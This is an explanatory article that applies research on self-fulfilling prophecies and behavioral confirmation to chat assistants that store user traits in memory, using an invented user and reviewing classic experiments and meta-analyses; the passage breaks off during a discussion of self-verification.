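# Behavioral confirmation when an AI assistant treats a user according to a stored trait

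## What is behavioral confirmation, and how could a chat assistant cause it?

Behavioral confirmation occurs when one party's expectation about another leads it to treat the other in a way that brings about the expected behavior. Social psychologists have studied this between people since at least the 1970s. It might also occur between a person and a chat assistant that remembers them.

Maya, an invented user, sends an assistant three worried messages the night before an exam. She says she has forgotten everything, then asks whether it is too late to revise one more topic and what happens if she fails. The assistant saves the line "User is anxious and needs reassurance" to its memory. Maya passes the exam. Weeks later, feeling calm, she pastes in a job offer and asks for a review. The assistant reads the stored line along with her request and opens its reply by telling her that nerves are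 normal before a big decision. It writes a long paragraph about the probation clause and never mentions that she could ask for more money. The reply makes Maya a little nervous, and she writes back to ask whether the probation clause is a bad sign. The assistant then adds a second line to its memory that also describes her as anxious.

Psychologists call the party that holds the expectation the perceiver and the party it is about the target. Here the assistant is the perceiver and Maya is the target. Because the perceiver is a program, "expectation" here means stored text that changes its outputs. The assistant has an expectation about Maya if the stored line about her changes the replies she gets, whether or not the assistant believes anything.

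The definition comes from research on people. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, described how a perceiver with a mistaken belief about a target may steer their interaction so that the target's behavior confirms the belief. They drew on sociologists of deviance such as Frank Tannenbaum, who argued in 1938 that a community that describes someone as delinquent helps bring out the traits it complains about. Snyder and Swann wanted to know whether this also happens in an ordinary encounter between two strangers.

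### Merton's requirement that the belief start out false

Both build on a broader idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false idea come true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumor spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, depositors line up to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Predictions about people can become part of the situation they describe, unlike predictions about Halley's comet, which Merton pointed out have no influence on its orbit.

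This definition requires the initial belief to be false. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumor would have been a correct forecast. The bank was solvent until the rumor made it fail, yet the people who spread the rumor can cite the failure as proof that they were right all along. Merton called the result a "reign of error".

One of his shorter examples resembles Maya's evening. A student who feels sure of failing spends more time worrying than studying, and then does poorly on the exam. The student both holds the expectation and fulfills it. Behavioral confirmation is the two-party version, in which the perceiver holds the expectation and the target's behavior confirms it.

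An entry saying "Maya was worried about tomorrow's exam" would have been true. The assistant's version drops the exam and the date, which turns one evening's mood into a stored trait, a lasting description of her character or condition that the assistant uses in later conversations. If Maya is ordinarily steady, that description is false and meets Merton's condition. Many real entries will be half true, though, and the strict definition then covers only the exaggerated part. A mildly worried user who becomes a very worried one has partly confirmed an accurate entry and partly been changed by it. Psychologists have tended to state the idea more loosely. *Interpreting interpersonal behavior* (1986), an article in *Science*, describes expectations as drawing out behavior that seems to confirm them "even when the expectancies might have been mistaken", which leaves room for expectations that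 were partly right.

A prophecy can also change people's behavior in a way that keeps it from coming true. Merton mentioned this possibility in a footnote and set it aside. Maya, for example, might find the soothing tone irritating and answer more briskly than she otherwise would.

### The four links, and a possible fifth

For the assistant to confirm its own entry about Maya, four things have to happen in order:

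1. The assistant stores a trait.
2. Its treatment of the user changes. Treatment covers tone, questions, warnings and advice, and also whatever the assistant leaves out, such as the missing remark about salary.
3. The user's behavior changes in response.
4. The assistant takes that behavior as evidence for the trait, and keeps or strengthens the entry.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Maya may delete the line. The line may stay in storage but make no difference to the reply. She may skip the reassuring paragraph and go straight to the salary. Or she may ask worried questions that are never saved to memory. Evidence for one link is therefore only weak evidence for the whole loop. If the changes in treatment, behavior and memory each followed half the time, independently, a stored trait would complete the loop one time in eight. No published study appears to have followed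 all four links with a chat assistant and a real user. The existing evidence is about separate links, and much of it comes from research on people.

Maya also has to interpret the assistant's reply before she reacts to it. She could read the reassurance as politeness, as the way the assistant talks to everybody, or as a sign that the offer contains something to worry about. The last reading seems the most likely to produce worried questions, and it is reasonable, because she asked for a review thinking the assistant might spot problems she had missed.

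Snyder and Swann proposed a further step, in which the target adopts the perceiver's description. They thought this could happen when the new behavior does not conflict too much with the target's self-image. They expected few such conflicts because most people already think they have many different traits, including contradictory ones. A target who accepts the description can then carry it into other relationships, where other people will respond to it.

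Whether the behavior carries over to a new partner should depend on how the target explains it. Dispositional attribution means explaining one's own behavior by the kind of person one is rather than by the circumstances. In Snyder and Swann's experiment, the behavior carried over only when targets had explained it this way. If Maya thinks, "I asked all that because I'm a worrier," she may go on to tell a friend, a recruiter or a different assistant that she gets anxious about decisions. The new assistant would then store that description, which would seem reliable because it came from her. If she instead thinks, "I asked because that reply made the probation clause sound ominous," the effect probably ends with the conversation.

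### How an assistant's memory works

A language model produces each reply from the text it receives, called its context. The context includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the product inserts. Information from one chat reaches the next only if the product adds it to the context. Memory is a system around the model that saves text, retrieves it later, and places it in the context.

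Chat assistants have steadily come to save memories more automatically, and neither ChatGPT nor Claude now requires Maya to say "remember this". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about its newest memory system, ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024 by saving notes during a conversation, and it depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes a memory from many past chats without a request from the user, and the 2026 system builds on that process. Anthropic's Claude now saves topics as the user chats instead of summarizing conversations after they end, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the company's August 2026 announcement.

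According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the answer. Traits may therefore be retrieved more often than ordinary facts. A seat preference is relevant to little besides flights, while "needs reassurance" could seem relevant to a question about a job offer, a rash or a broken boiler.

The placing step is easiest to see in OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a guide that shows developers how to build a sample travel agent (not ChatGPT). At the start of each session, the program inserts the traveler's profile and a list of notes into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The agent saves candidate notes during the conversation, and a separate step afterwards merges the durable ones into long-term memory. In the guide's example, "prefers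 aisle seats" should affect future trips, but a wish for a window seat on one overnight flight should not. Maya's exam worry, like the window-seat request, should not carry over to later sessions. OpenAI calls the merging step the most error-prone part of the design and lists saving speculative signals as lasting memories among its common failures.

Stored text can change what an assistant produces. The OpenAI post on dreaming shows pairs of answers to the same questions, with and without memory. Asked to plan some free days in Singapore, the assistant without memory suggests dinner on the first evening at a hawker center, a hall of cheap food stalls. With memory, it steers the traveler toward restaurants that take reservations, because this user dislikes cramped solo seating. OpenAI picked these examples to promote a feature, and they involve preferences, so they support only the simplest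 form of the second link, that a stored line alters the reply. They contain no evidence about traits or about how users respond. The example still resembles behavioral confirmation, because a traveler who follows the second plan will eat at fewer hawker stalls and have fewer chances to discover, or to let the assistant discover, that the seating is fine.

A current product might not store a trait like Maya's anxiety by default. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude does not store health and other sensitive topics unless the user turns that on, but that it does remember communication preferences, among other things. A note that Maya has anxiety might well be excluded as a health topic, but a note that she likes a reassuring tone looks more like a communication preference and could have much the same effect on the job-offer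 reply.

Research designs can make this process more explicit. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a system in which a language model fills in a user profile and revises it as conversations go on. The profile includes personality traits, along with age, interests and preferred tone, and another component uses it to tailor replies. In such a design, software stores the trait, changes the treatment and updates the entry, so the user's reaction is the only step in behavioral confirmation that the software doesn't carry out.

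Maya could find out what her assistant has stored. Claude lists its saved topics in the settings, where users can read, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT offers a memory summary and sometimes shows the sources behind a personalized answer, though OpenAI cautions that both may be incomplete. Most users probably seldom look, but behavioral confirmation doesn't require them to know how they have been labeled. In Snyder and Swann's experiment, only the perceiver received the label. This differs from what the philosopher Ian Hacking called "looping effects", which arise when people react to a classification they know about.

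### Three reasons a stored trait can look right

Suppose that after a few months Maya's assistant has stored five entries about her anxiety, each from a different conversation. Together, they look like a well-supported description of her, and they may be one.

The original entry could have been accurate. In that case, Maya worries about most decisions, the exam was a typical case, and she would have asked her worried questions about the probation clause whatever the assistant said first.

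Or the assistant could have misread her. Maya writes, "Can you check the notice period again?" because the offer letter gives two different figures. An assistant with "needs reassurance" in its context records this as another request for comfort. Psychologists call this perceptual confirmation, in which the perceiver reads the target's behavior as fitting the expectation even though the behavior has not changed.

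The remaining possibility is behavioral confirmation, in which the assistant's treatment of Maya causes her to write messages that any reader would call anxious.

Two checks would separate these explanations. One is to compare her messages with those she would have sent if the entry hadn't existed. The other is to show her actual messages to a reader who has never seen the entry.

| Explanation | Her messages with the entry in use | Her messages without the entry | Verdict of a reader who has not seen the entry |
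|---|---|---|---|
| The entry was accurate | Worried | Worried | Worried |
| The assistant misread her | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| The treatment produced the behavior | Worried | Calm | Worried |

Merton applied the first check to a much graver case. White trade unionists of his day justified excluding Black workers from their unions by saying that Black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that exclusion had left those workers with few other jobs to take. As evidence, he pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in the industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. That change is hard to reconcile with the idea that the strikebreaking came from the workers' character.

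More than one of these explanations can apply at once. *Interpreting interpersonal behavior* gives both selective processing and elicited behavior as reasons why people tend to find what they expect, and either could add to a trait that was partly there already. Maya may be somewhat anxious to begin with, and in the same conversation the assistant may both overestimate her anxiety and increase it. Her chat history can't be used to work out how much each contributed, because once the entry is in use, every message she sends goes to an assistant that has already classed her as anxious.

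## How does one person's expectation change another person's behavior?

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with strangers. Typically, the experimenters give one person (the perceiver) a false belief about another (the target), let the two interact, and measure how the target behaves. They assign the beliefs at random, so differences in the targets' characters are unlikely to explain later differences in their behavior. These experiments support the middle steps of behavioral confirmation, in which an expectation changes how the perceiver treats the target and that treatment changes how the target behaves. The perceivers were all human, though, and a chat assistant may not have the same effect.

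### A telephone call and a false photograph

In 1977 the psychologists Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid published an experiment in which male students talked by telephone with female students they had never met. Before the call, the experimenters gave each man a snapshot of an attractive or unattractive woman and led him to believe she was his partner, though she was someone else. The women on the phone knew nothing about the snapshots. Men who received a snapshot of an attractive woman expected a sociable, poised and funny partner, while the others expected someone awkward and withdrawn.

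Each pair talked for ten minutes, and a tape recorder captured the two voices on separate channels. Judges who knew nothing about the snapshots listened to the woman's channel alone. They rated the women as friendlier and more sociable when the man on the other end had believed he was talking to an attractive woman.

Recording the voices separately let the experimenters rule out perceptual confirmation. Unlike the men, the judges had no expectation that could bias how they heard the woman. They also couldn't hear the man, so his warmth couldn't influence their view of her. Any difference they noticed had to be in what she said or how she said it.

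The woman never saw the snapshot and only heard the man's voice, so whatever changed her behavior must have come through the way he talked. Other judges, who heard only the men, rated those who had seen an attractive snapshot as warmer and more outgoing. But so much happens in an unscripted conversation that we can't tell which part of the man's manner made the difference. He might have joked more, asked more about her, or sounded pleased to be there.

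### Loud noise from a supposedly hostile opponent

Snyder and Swann replaced conversation with a game in which they could measure hostility as a number. They recruited 108 male students in groups of three. In each group, two men competed over 24 rounds to release a telegraph key faster after a signal, while the third waited in another room. The competitors took turns, three rounds at a time, controlling a "noise weapon" that played a sound into the other man's headphones. The sound ranged from level 1, which was inoffensive, to level 6, which was very irritating but not painful.

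One competitor, the perceiver, first read a questionnaire that he thought his opponent had filled in, but the experimenters had written it. In one version, the opponent loved contact sports and described himself as aggressive, insensitive and cruel. In the other, he enjoyed sailing and writing poetry, and described himself as kind and cooperative. The perceiver then had the first turn with the noise weapon. Of the 18 perceivers who expected a hostile opponent, 11 (61.1%) chose noise that averaged in the upper half of the scale, compared with 5 of the 18 (27.7%) who expected a gentle one. One perceiver explained afterwards, "Aggressive people play hard. I was just playing his game."

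Targets labeled hostile responded with louder noise, averaging about level 4.0, compared with about 3.1 for targets labeled gentle. The targets had never seen the questionnaires, so they were reacting to the noise they heard in their headphones.

The experimenters then tested whether the target would behave the same way with someone new. The man who had been waiting, who knew nothing about the target, took the perceiver's place, and this time the target had the first turn with the noise weapon. The experimenters had also steered each target toward one of two explanations of his own behavior. They encouraged half the targets to make a dispositional attribution by telling them that the noise people choose depends on what type of person they are and, after the first game, asking how their own way of reacting had influenced their choices. They told the other half that the choice depends on how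 the opponent behaves, and asked them about the opponent's competitiveness.

| Explanation the experimenters encouraged | Label the first opponent had read | Average noise toward the first opponent | Average noise toward the new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own character | Hostile | 4.12 | 4.30 |
| The target's own character | Gentle | 3.17 | 2.70 |
| The opponent's conduct | Hostile | 3.92 | 3.35 |
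| The opponent's conduct | Gentle | 3.02 | 3.77 |

Against the first opponent, the label made a difference of about 0.9 whichever explanation the target had heard. Snyder and Swann concluded that the targets were simply treating their opponents as their opponents had treated them, rather than first deciding that they themselves were hostile and then acting on it.

The old label affected behavior toward the new opponent only among targets whom the experimenters had encouraged to attribute their behavior to their own character. Those men averaged 4.30 if their first opponent had thought them hostile and 2.70 if he had thought them gentle. The gap was already present in the first three rounds, before the new opponent's first turn with the noise weapon. Among the other targets, the averages were 3.35 and 3.77, a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance.

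The new opponents also rated the men they had played. In the groups that had heard about character, they rated the once "hostile" targets as more aggressive than the once "gentle" ones (3.66 against 2.75). The label one man read thus led a second man to behave in a way that gave a third the same impression.

### How far to trust the carryover result

The 36 groups of three were spread over four conditions, so each average in the table comes from about nine targets. One man who chose level 6 throughout instead of level 2 would raise his condition's average by 0.44. The main carryover difference of 1.60 is too large to be explained by one such man, but an experiment this small gives only a rough estimate of the true difference.

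Snyder and Swann also didn't check whether the targets had adopted the explanations they were given. They acknowledged that a check would have been desirable, but left it out because the targets were already rating themselves as part of the manipulation and further questions might have revealed its purpose. They added that people often can't report accurately how they explain their own behavior. So the claim that some targets had come to see themselves as hostile is inferred from the noise they made.

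The results may also reflect the instructions, which contained advice on how to win as well as an explanation. Targets in the character condition heard that people do best with a strategy that fits their own personality, which is a reason to keep the same strategy against anyone. The others heard that people do best when they take the opponent's strategy into account, which is a reason to start afresh with a new opponent. Both groups could have followed this advice without any change in how they saw themselves. The finding that carryover depends on dispositional attribution is plausible and fits the data, but this experiment cannot rule out that targets were just following the advice.

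The noise and telephone experiments both compared perceivers who held opposite expectations, and neither included perceivers with no expectation. In the noise experiment, the hostile label may therefore have raised the noise, the gentle label may have lowered it, or both. For Maya, the comparison is between an entry that calls her anxious and no entry, and that difference could well be smaller.

### The same treatment without the belief

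In the experiments so far, the belief and the treatment occurred together. Word, Zanna and Cooper (1974) separated them in two experiments on job interviews, reported in *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction*.

In the first experiment, white participants interviewed Black and white applicants. The applicants worked for the researchers, who had trained them and were measuring the interviewers' behavior. According to the University of Oregon's *Word, Zanna, & Cooper*, a summary of the paper, the interviewers kept farther away from Black applicants, gave them shorter interviews and made more speech errors with them. The researchers also measured eye contact, forward lean and shoulder angle. Psychologists use the term "immediacy" for such behavior, which brings two people closer or keeps them apart.

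In the second experiment, the researchers trained white interviewers to use either the distant manner that Black applicants had received or the closer one that white applicants had received. The new applicants were all white. Judges thought the applicants who were treated distantly performed worse and seemed more nervous. These applicants also sat farther from their interviewers, made more speech errors, and thought their interviewers were less friendly and less competent.

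The trained interviewers were following a script, so their manner was enough to produce the poorer performance, without any belief about a particular applicant. An employer who watched only the applicants might have concluded that one group was less suited to the job, even though the interviewers' manner had created the difference.

The first experiment examined how perceivers treated targets, and the second examined how targets responded to that treatment, but the two used different people. Word and colleagues assumed that negative stereotypes caused the interviewers' behavior in the first experiment but did not measure those stereotypes. The second experiment combined distance, hesitant speech and brevity, so it can't show which of them unsettled the applicants. It also doesn't show how Black applicants, who may have been treated this way many times before, would have reacted, because its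 applicants were white.

The same separation would be easy to arrange with an assistant. A researcher could take the reply that Maya's assistant writes when the entry is in its context and show it to people who have no stored entries. If they became more worried than people who saw the ordinary reply, the wording would have caused the difference. This would test the step from treatment to behavior without a memory system.

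Warm treatment can also be harmful, which matters for Maya because her assistant is, if anything, too kind. *When interviewers desire to confirm negative expectations* describes simulated job interviews in which some interviewers aimed to confirm a negative expectation of the applicant. These interviewers were warmer toward their applicants but asked relatively few questions, and the applicants performed relatively poorly as a result. The applicants still came away with an inflated view of themselves, so asking them how the interview went would not have revealed the problem.

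Other interviewers in that study aimed to form an accurate impression. They gathered more information from the applicants they expected little of, which reduced the effect of the expectation. In both cases, the applicant's performance depended partly on how much chance the interviewer gave them to show what they could do. Similarly, when Maya's assistant comforts her about the job offer and leaves out the salary, it gives her little chance to come across as a confident negotiator.

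### Questions that leave room for only one kind of answer

An interviewer can also influence the target by choosing which questions to ask. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, gave students a description of a typical extravert or a typical introvert and asked them to find out how well it fitted a stranger. The students picked 12 questions from a list of 26. Student raters had earlier sorted the list by the kind of person people would typically ask each question. Eleven were for someone already known to be an extravert, such as what she would do to liven up a party. Ten were for a known introvert, such as what makes it hard for her to open up to people. The other five, on subjects like charities and career goals, were neutral.

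Students testing for extraversion mostly chose questions about extraverted behavior, and students testing for introversion tended to choose questions about introverted behavior. Forty pairs of strangers then held the interviews over microphones and headphones. As in the telephone experiment, the judges heard only the targets' answers and didn't know what the interviewers were testing. They rated targets who had been tested for extraversion as more extraverted overall, and the differences were clearest in how poised and confident the targets sounded. The statistical evidence for the overall difference was modest (p = .04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 25).

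These interviewers had no reason to think that the description was true, but just checking it was enough to bias the conversation. In a further test, the experimenters told some students that 23 of the 30 women in the target's sorority were extraverts, and told others that only 7 were. The students understood the odds but still chose the same kind of questions. Even when 30 students competed for a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions, only two planned equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions. If an assistant behaved like these students, softening Maya's entry to "may be anxious" would not necessarily make its questions more balanced.

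Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argued in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people treat conversation as cooperative and try to supply what a question asks for. Most people have been outgoing on some occasions and shy on others, so they can find an honest example of either. Someone who is asked "In what situations do you wish you could be more outgoing?" will usually think of one.

To test this, they had the same four women answer six of the extravert questions and six of the introvert ones. Male students who heard only the answers then rated the women on a scale from one to seven, with higher numbers meaning more extraverted. The average rating was 5.47 after the extravert questions and 3.49 after the introvert ones. Since the same women gave both sets of answers, a difference in personality could not have produced the gap.

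Sometimes a person rejects the premise of a question. Swann and colleagues mention a very introverted person who, when an interviewer asked how to liven up a party, replied, "I have never been to a party in my life." They considered such replies extremely rare, but more likely when the question clashes with how people see themselves.

The women may have told the truth both times and changed only which truths they told, so it is debatable whether answering a one-sided question counts as a change in behavior. Still, a listener hears only the truths they told, and a memory system could save only those.

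### What happens when better questions are available

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok replied that people do not generally give up information to get confirmation. The original list consisted largely of questions one would ask people whose type was already known. Many of these questions presupposed the trait, so the answers could reveal little about whether the target had it.

Trope and Bassok therefore looked at how diagnostic each question was, meaning how well its answer distinguishes extraverts from introverts. The usual measure for an answer is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that answer from an extravert divided by the probability of getting it from an introvert. Multiplying the earlier odds that the person is an extravert rather than an introvert by this ratio gives the odds after the answer.

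Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interviewer thinks a target is equally likely to be an extravert or an introvert and asks, "Do you usually start conversations with strangers?" If 80% of extraverts and 20% of introverts would answer yes, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 4 and makes the odds four to one in favor of extraversion, while a no makes them four to one against. If the interviewer instead asks how the target would liven up a party, perhaps 95% of extraverts and 90% of introverts could come up with an idea. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, so hearing an idea should hardly change the interviewer's mind, even though it may sound like just what an extravert would say.

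When Trope and Bassok gave people lists of more and less diagnostic questions, people preferred the more diagnostic ones. This weakens the claim that perceivers set out to confirm what they suspect, but not the finding that targets tend to give matching answers to leading questions.

An assistant writes its own questions instead of choosing them from a list, so the practical issue is which questions it tends to write. If it asks Maya "What worries you most about this offer?", it assumes that she is worried, and she can answer helpfully only by naming a worry. If it asks "How do you feel about the offer?", she can say that she is pleased with it and would like more money.

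### Three routes from treatment to behavior

The experiments point to three ways in which Maya might come to look anxious because her assistant expects it.

Maya might return the treatment she receives. The targets in the noise game answered loud noise with loud noise, and the job applicants moved away from interviewers who kept their distance. But people rarely answer reassurance with reassurance, so Maya is more likely to return the assistant's serious tone, for example by answering its long, careful paragraph about the probation clause with an equally careful question. If the noise experiment is a guide, she could do this without seeing herself any differently, and her seriousness should fade when she talks to someone with a lighter tone.

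Or she might just answer the question she gets. The assistant ends its review by asking which part of the offer worries her most. Maya is calm, but she has been asked to pick a part, so she names the probation clause. She may feel no more anxious than before, but her message now contains a worry in her own words. A memory system that saved only her answer would have no record of the question that prompted it.

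She might also accept the role the assistant offers her. It tells her that it knows she finds decisions stressful and suggests going through the contract one step at a time. She agrees, asks it to check each clause, and comes back for approval before she replies to the employer. She could be doing this out of politeness or convenience. She could also start to believe that she is someone who can't handle decisions alone. This belief is a dispositional attribution, so its effects could outlast the conversation.

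The evidence for this third route is the thinnest. In the noise experiment, the experimenters used instructions and a slanted questionnaire to encourage targets to attribute their behavior to their own character, while the opponents only made noise. Snyder and Swann therefore did not show that a perceiver's treatment alone can cause a dispositional attribution. An assistant that tells Maya she finds decisions stressful would fill both roles by treating her as anxious and supplying the explanation for whatever she did next.

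## How large are these effects, and when do people resist them?

A laboratory experiment can show that one person's expectation changes another's behavior, but a ten-minute phone call between strangers is weak evidence about months of ordinary contact. Most of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from schools, where researchers have given teachers false information about their pupils since the 1960s and found small effects on average. Other experiments show that people often resist an expectation that contradicts how they see themselves. This evidence mainly concerns the step from the perceiver's treatment to the target's behavior.

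### The Pygmalion experiment

In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Rosenthal and Jacobson described an experiment at an American elementary school they called Oak School. The children took an ordinary IQ test, which their teachers believed was a new test that could identify pupils about to make a leap in learning. The researchers chose about 20% of the children at random and told the teachers that these pupils would "bloom". Eight months later the children took the test again.

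The labeled children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. A difference of 3.8 points would arise by chance about two times in 100. Most of the difference came from the two youngest grades. When one person's high expectations improve another's performance, psychologists call it the Pygmalion effect, after this experiment.

| Grade | Labeled children | Their average gain | Average gain of other children | Difference |
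|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |

Across grades three to six combined, the labeled children's advantage was about one point. The famous result therefore depends on the 19 labeled children in the first two grades. Nearly half of them gained 20 points or more, compared with about a fifth of their classmates.

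On reasoning, one of the test's two parts, labeled girls gained about 18 points more than other girls, while labeled boys gained about 4 points less than other boys. When Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two Midwestern schools, the pattern reversed, with labeled boys gaining more than other boys and labeled girls gaining less than other girls. The label made no difference to total IQ there. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this in a footnote and said they had no ready explanation. Two strong results in opposite directions suggest that at least one was an accident of the particular children or test.

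### Thorndike's objection to the IQ test

The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike reviewed the book in 1968 and argued that the test was useless for the youngest children. In one first-grade class, the 19 unlabeled children began with an average reasoning IQ of about 31, which would indicate severe intellectual disability in nearly all of them, yet their average verbal IQ was about 96. Thorndike argued that such an implausible score cast doubt on the test's other scores too. He also pointed out that young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they are willing to try the questions.

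Rosenthal replied that a faulty starting score did not invalidate a later increase on the same test. Random assignment gives this reply some support, because a bad test should affect labeled and unlabeled children equally, as should regression toward the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time. But random assignment evens out differences reliably only in large groups, and one of these classes had just two labeled children. In five of the six first- and second-grade classes, the labeled children already had higher average reasoning scores before their teachers learned of the labels.

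Thorndike also suspected the teachers of coaching the children they expected to do well, because the teachers gave the final test themselves. To check, Rosenthal and Jacobson had an administrator from outside the school retest three classes. She didn't know which children were labeled, and their advantage was at least as large in her results. But a 1972 experiment by Pellegrini and Hicks found a large effect when the testers knew which children had the label and a much smaller one when they didn't.

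So the experiment is weak evidence that expectations raise intelligence. The later evidence is better on a separate question, whether expectations change how pupils do at school.

### Teachers who already knew their pupils

*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combines the results of 18 experiments, including the original, in a meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two points on an IQ test with the usual standard deviation of 15. The effect was statistically significant in only five experiments, and in eight of the others the unlabeled children did slightly better.

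Raudenbush suspected that many of the experiments had never created an expectation. A teacher who has taught a child for months has good reason to ignore a surprising test result. He therefore compared the experiments by how long the teachers had known their pupils before receiving the false information. The last column of the table gives his averages in IQ points, again using a standard deviation of 15.

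| Weeks of contact before the false information | Experiments | Average effect in standard deviations | Rough equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −1 |

Prior contact accounted for more than half of the variation between experiments. In one of them, where the teachers had already known the children for about 19 weeks, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement. This suggests that familiarity stopped teachers from forming the false expectation. It isn't evidence that an expectation has little effect once someone holds it.

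The pattern may have other causes, because the experiments Raudenbush compared differed in more than timing. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to work harder at convincing them. One falsified the children's grades and past teacher ratings as well as their IQ scores, and in another experiment the principal met each teacher to stress the scores' importance. Larger experiments also tended to find smaller effects. When Raudenbush adjusted for the size of the experiments, the link with prior contact remained, but a combined test that gave larger experiments more weight showed no overall effect of expectations on IQ.

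Age explained the results less neatly than the Oak School experiment had suggested. Among the experiments with little prior contact, the effect was 0.31 in grades one and two, almost zero in grades three to six, and 0.25 in grade seven. If the effect were larger in the early grades only because younger children are easier to influence, it should not have risen again in grade seven. Raudenbush suggested that teachers within a school tell one another about their pupils, so that teachers in the middle grades already knew something about the children they were given. The seventh graders had recently moved to junior high school, where their new teachers knew little about them.

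IQ is also unusually hard to change. Raudenbush cites a 1980 meta-analysis by Smith that put the average effect at 0.38 standard deviations for school achievement and 0.16 for IQ. An earlier review by Baker and Crist found significant effects in 11 of 14 studies that measured how teachers and pupils interacted, 6 of 12 that measured achievement, and none of the 9 that measured IQ. What Maya writes in her next few messages is more like classroom interaction than like intelligence, so the IQ experiments may understate how much an expectation could affect her.

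### Small effects and accurate expectations

In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of this research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are typically small. It remained unclear, they concluded, whether these prophecies affect intelligence or do more harm than good. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), they also noted that only slightly more than a third of attempts to replicate the original study had succeeded. That is more than chance alone should produce, and about what one would expect if the effect is small and many of the experiments were too small to detect it. It might also partly reflect a tendency to publish successes.

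Jussim and Harber's second point, which matters more for stored traits, is that teachers' expectations predict how pupils will do, but perhaps mostly because the teachers are right. Experiments can't show this because the researchers invent the expectations. Testing it requires recording what teachers in ordinary classrooms expect and comparing that with how their pupils were already doing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pupils a teacher expects most from finish the year 20 points ahead of those she expects least from, and that they were already 16 points ahead when she met them. Most of the gap then seems to be a difference she noticed rather than one she created. Her expectations might have caused the other 4 points, or she might have seen something the earlier tests missed, such as how hard each child worked. The calculation could also understate the effect of expectations,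 because the 16-point lead may come partly from those of earlier teachers.

*Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, a summary of Jussim's book, extends the argument from teachers' expectations to expectations in general, including stereotypes, and holds that they match reality mainly because they reflect it. Jussim has written much of the review literature on this side of the debate, so these works aren't independent confirmations of each other. But Raudenbush also found small average effects two decades earlier, using different methods.

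The point about accuracy applies to an assistant only to the extent that its entries are accurate. A teacher watches a child work for hours each day and sees test results that someone else has marked, whereas Maya's assistant wrote its entry after three messages on the night before an exam. The entry could be right, but the accuracy of teachers gives us little reason to think so.

### Do the effects fade or build up?

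A small effect could still matter if it grew every year. Alison Smith, Lee Jussim and Jacquelynne Eccles tested whether this happens in a long-term study of pupils, published in 1999. They found that teachers' early expectations had some self-fulfilling effect on achievement, but it generally faded over time. They called self-fulfilling prophecies "neither powerful nor pervasive". Jussim and Harber likewise concluded that the effects may be more likely to fade than to accumulate.

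But pupils usually change teachers every year, so the effects may fade partly because the teacher who held the mistaken belief is no longer teaching them. We can't tell from these studies what would happen if the same teacher taught the child throughout and kept the same mistaken belief.

These effects could also accumulate across people if several perceivers share an expectation. Stephanie Madon and colleagues found that children later drank the most when both parents had overestimated their drinking. Their research was observational, and parents who both expect trouble may know something that the researchers didn't measure. Jussim and Harber saw little sign that effects accumulate much across perceivers in classrooms.

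The effect can also be much larger for some people than it is on average. Jussim and Harber thought that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies might occur selectively among pupils from stigmatized groups. At Oak School, labeled children of Mexican families seemed to benefit more than other labeled children, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pupils who hear low expectations from many people may have fewer sources of encouragement to set against one teacher's opinion, which is a plausible explanation but not one these results establish.

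The same caution applies to users. An assistant would store "needs reassurance" mostly about people who had sounded distressed at least once, and the average effect on them might not be small even if it were small across all users.

### When the target has a different view

William Swann, who ran the noise-weapon experiment with Snyder, came to think that the early research had overlooked the target's part. He recalled in *Identity Negotiation* (1987) that most targets had confirmed what perceivers expected, but that some "vehemently resisted the labels with which they were tagged". He called this self-verification, a target's effort to make others see them as they see themselves. He argued that people do this partly because a stable view of themselves makes the world more predictable, and partly because it keeps them out of situations they can't handle.

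In an experiment published in 1984, Swann and Robin Ely tested the two processes against each other. Perceivers interviewed women students after reading a description of how extraverted each woman was, which always contradicted her own view. Some of the women were certain of their self-view and others were not, and the experimenters varied how certain the perceivers were of the description. The perceivers tended to ask questions that invited the women to describe themselves wrongly.

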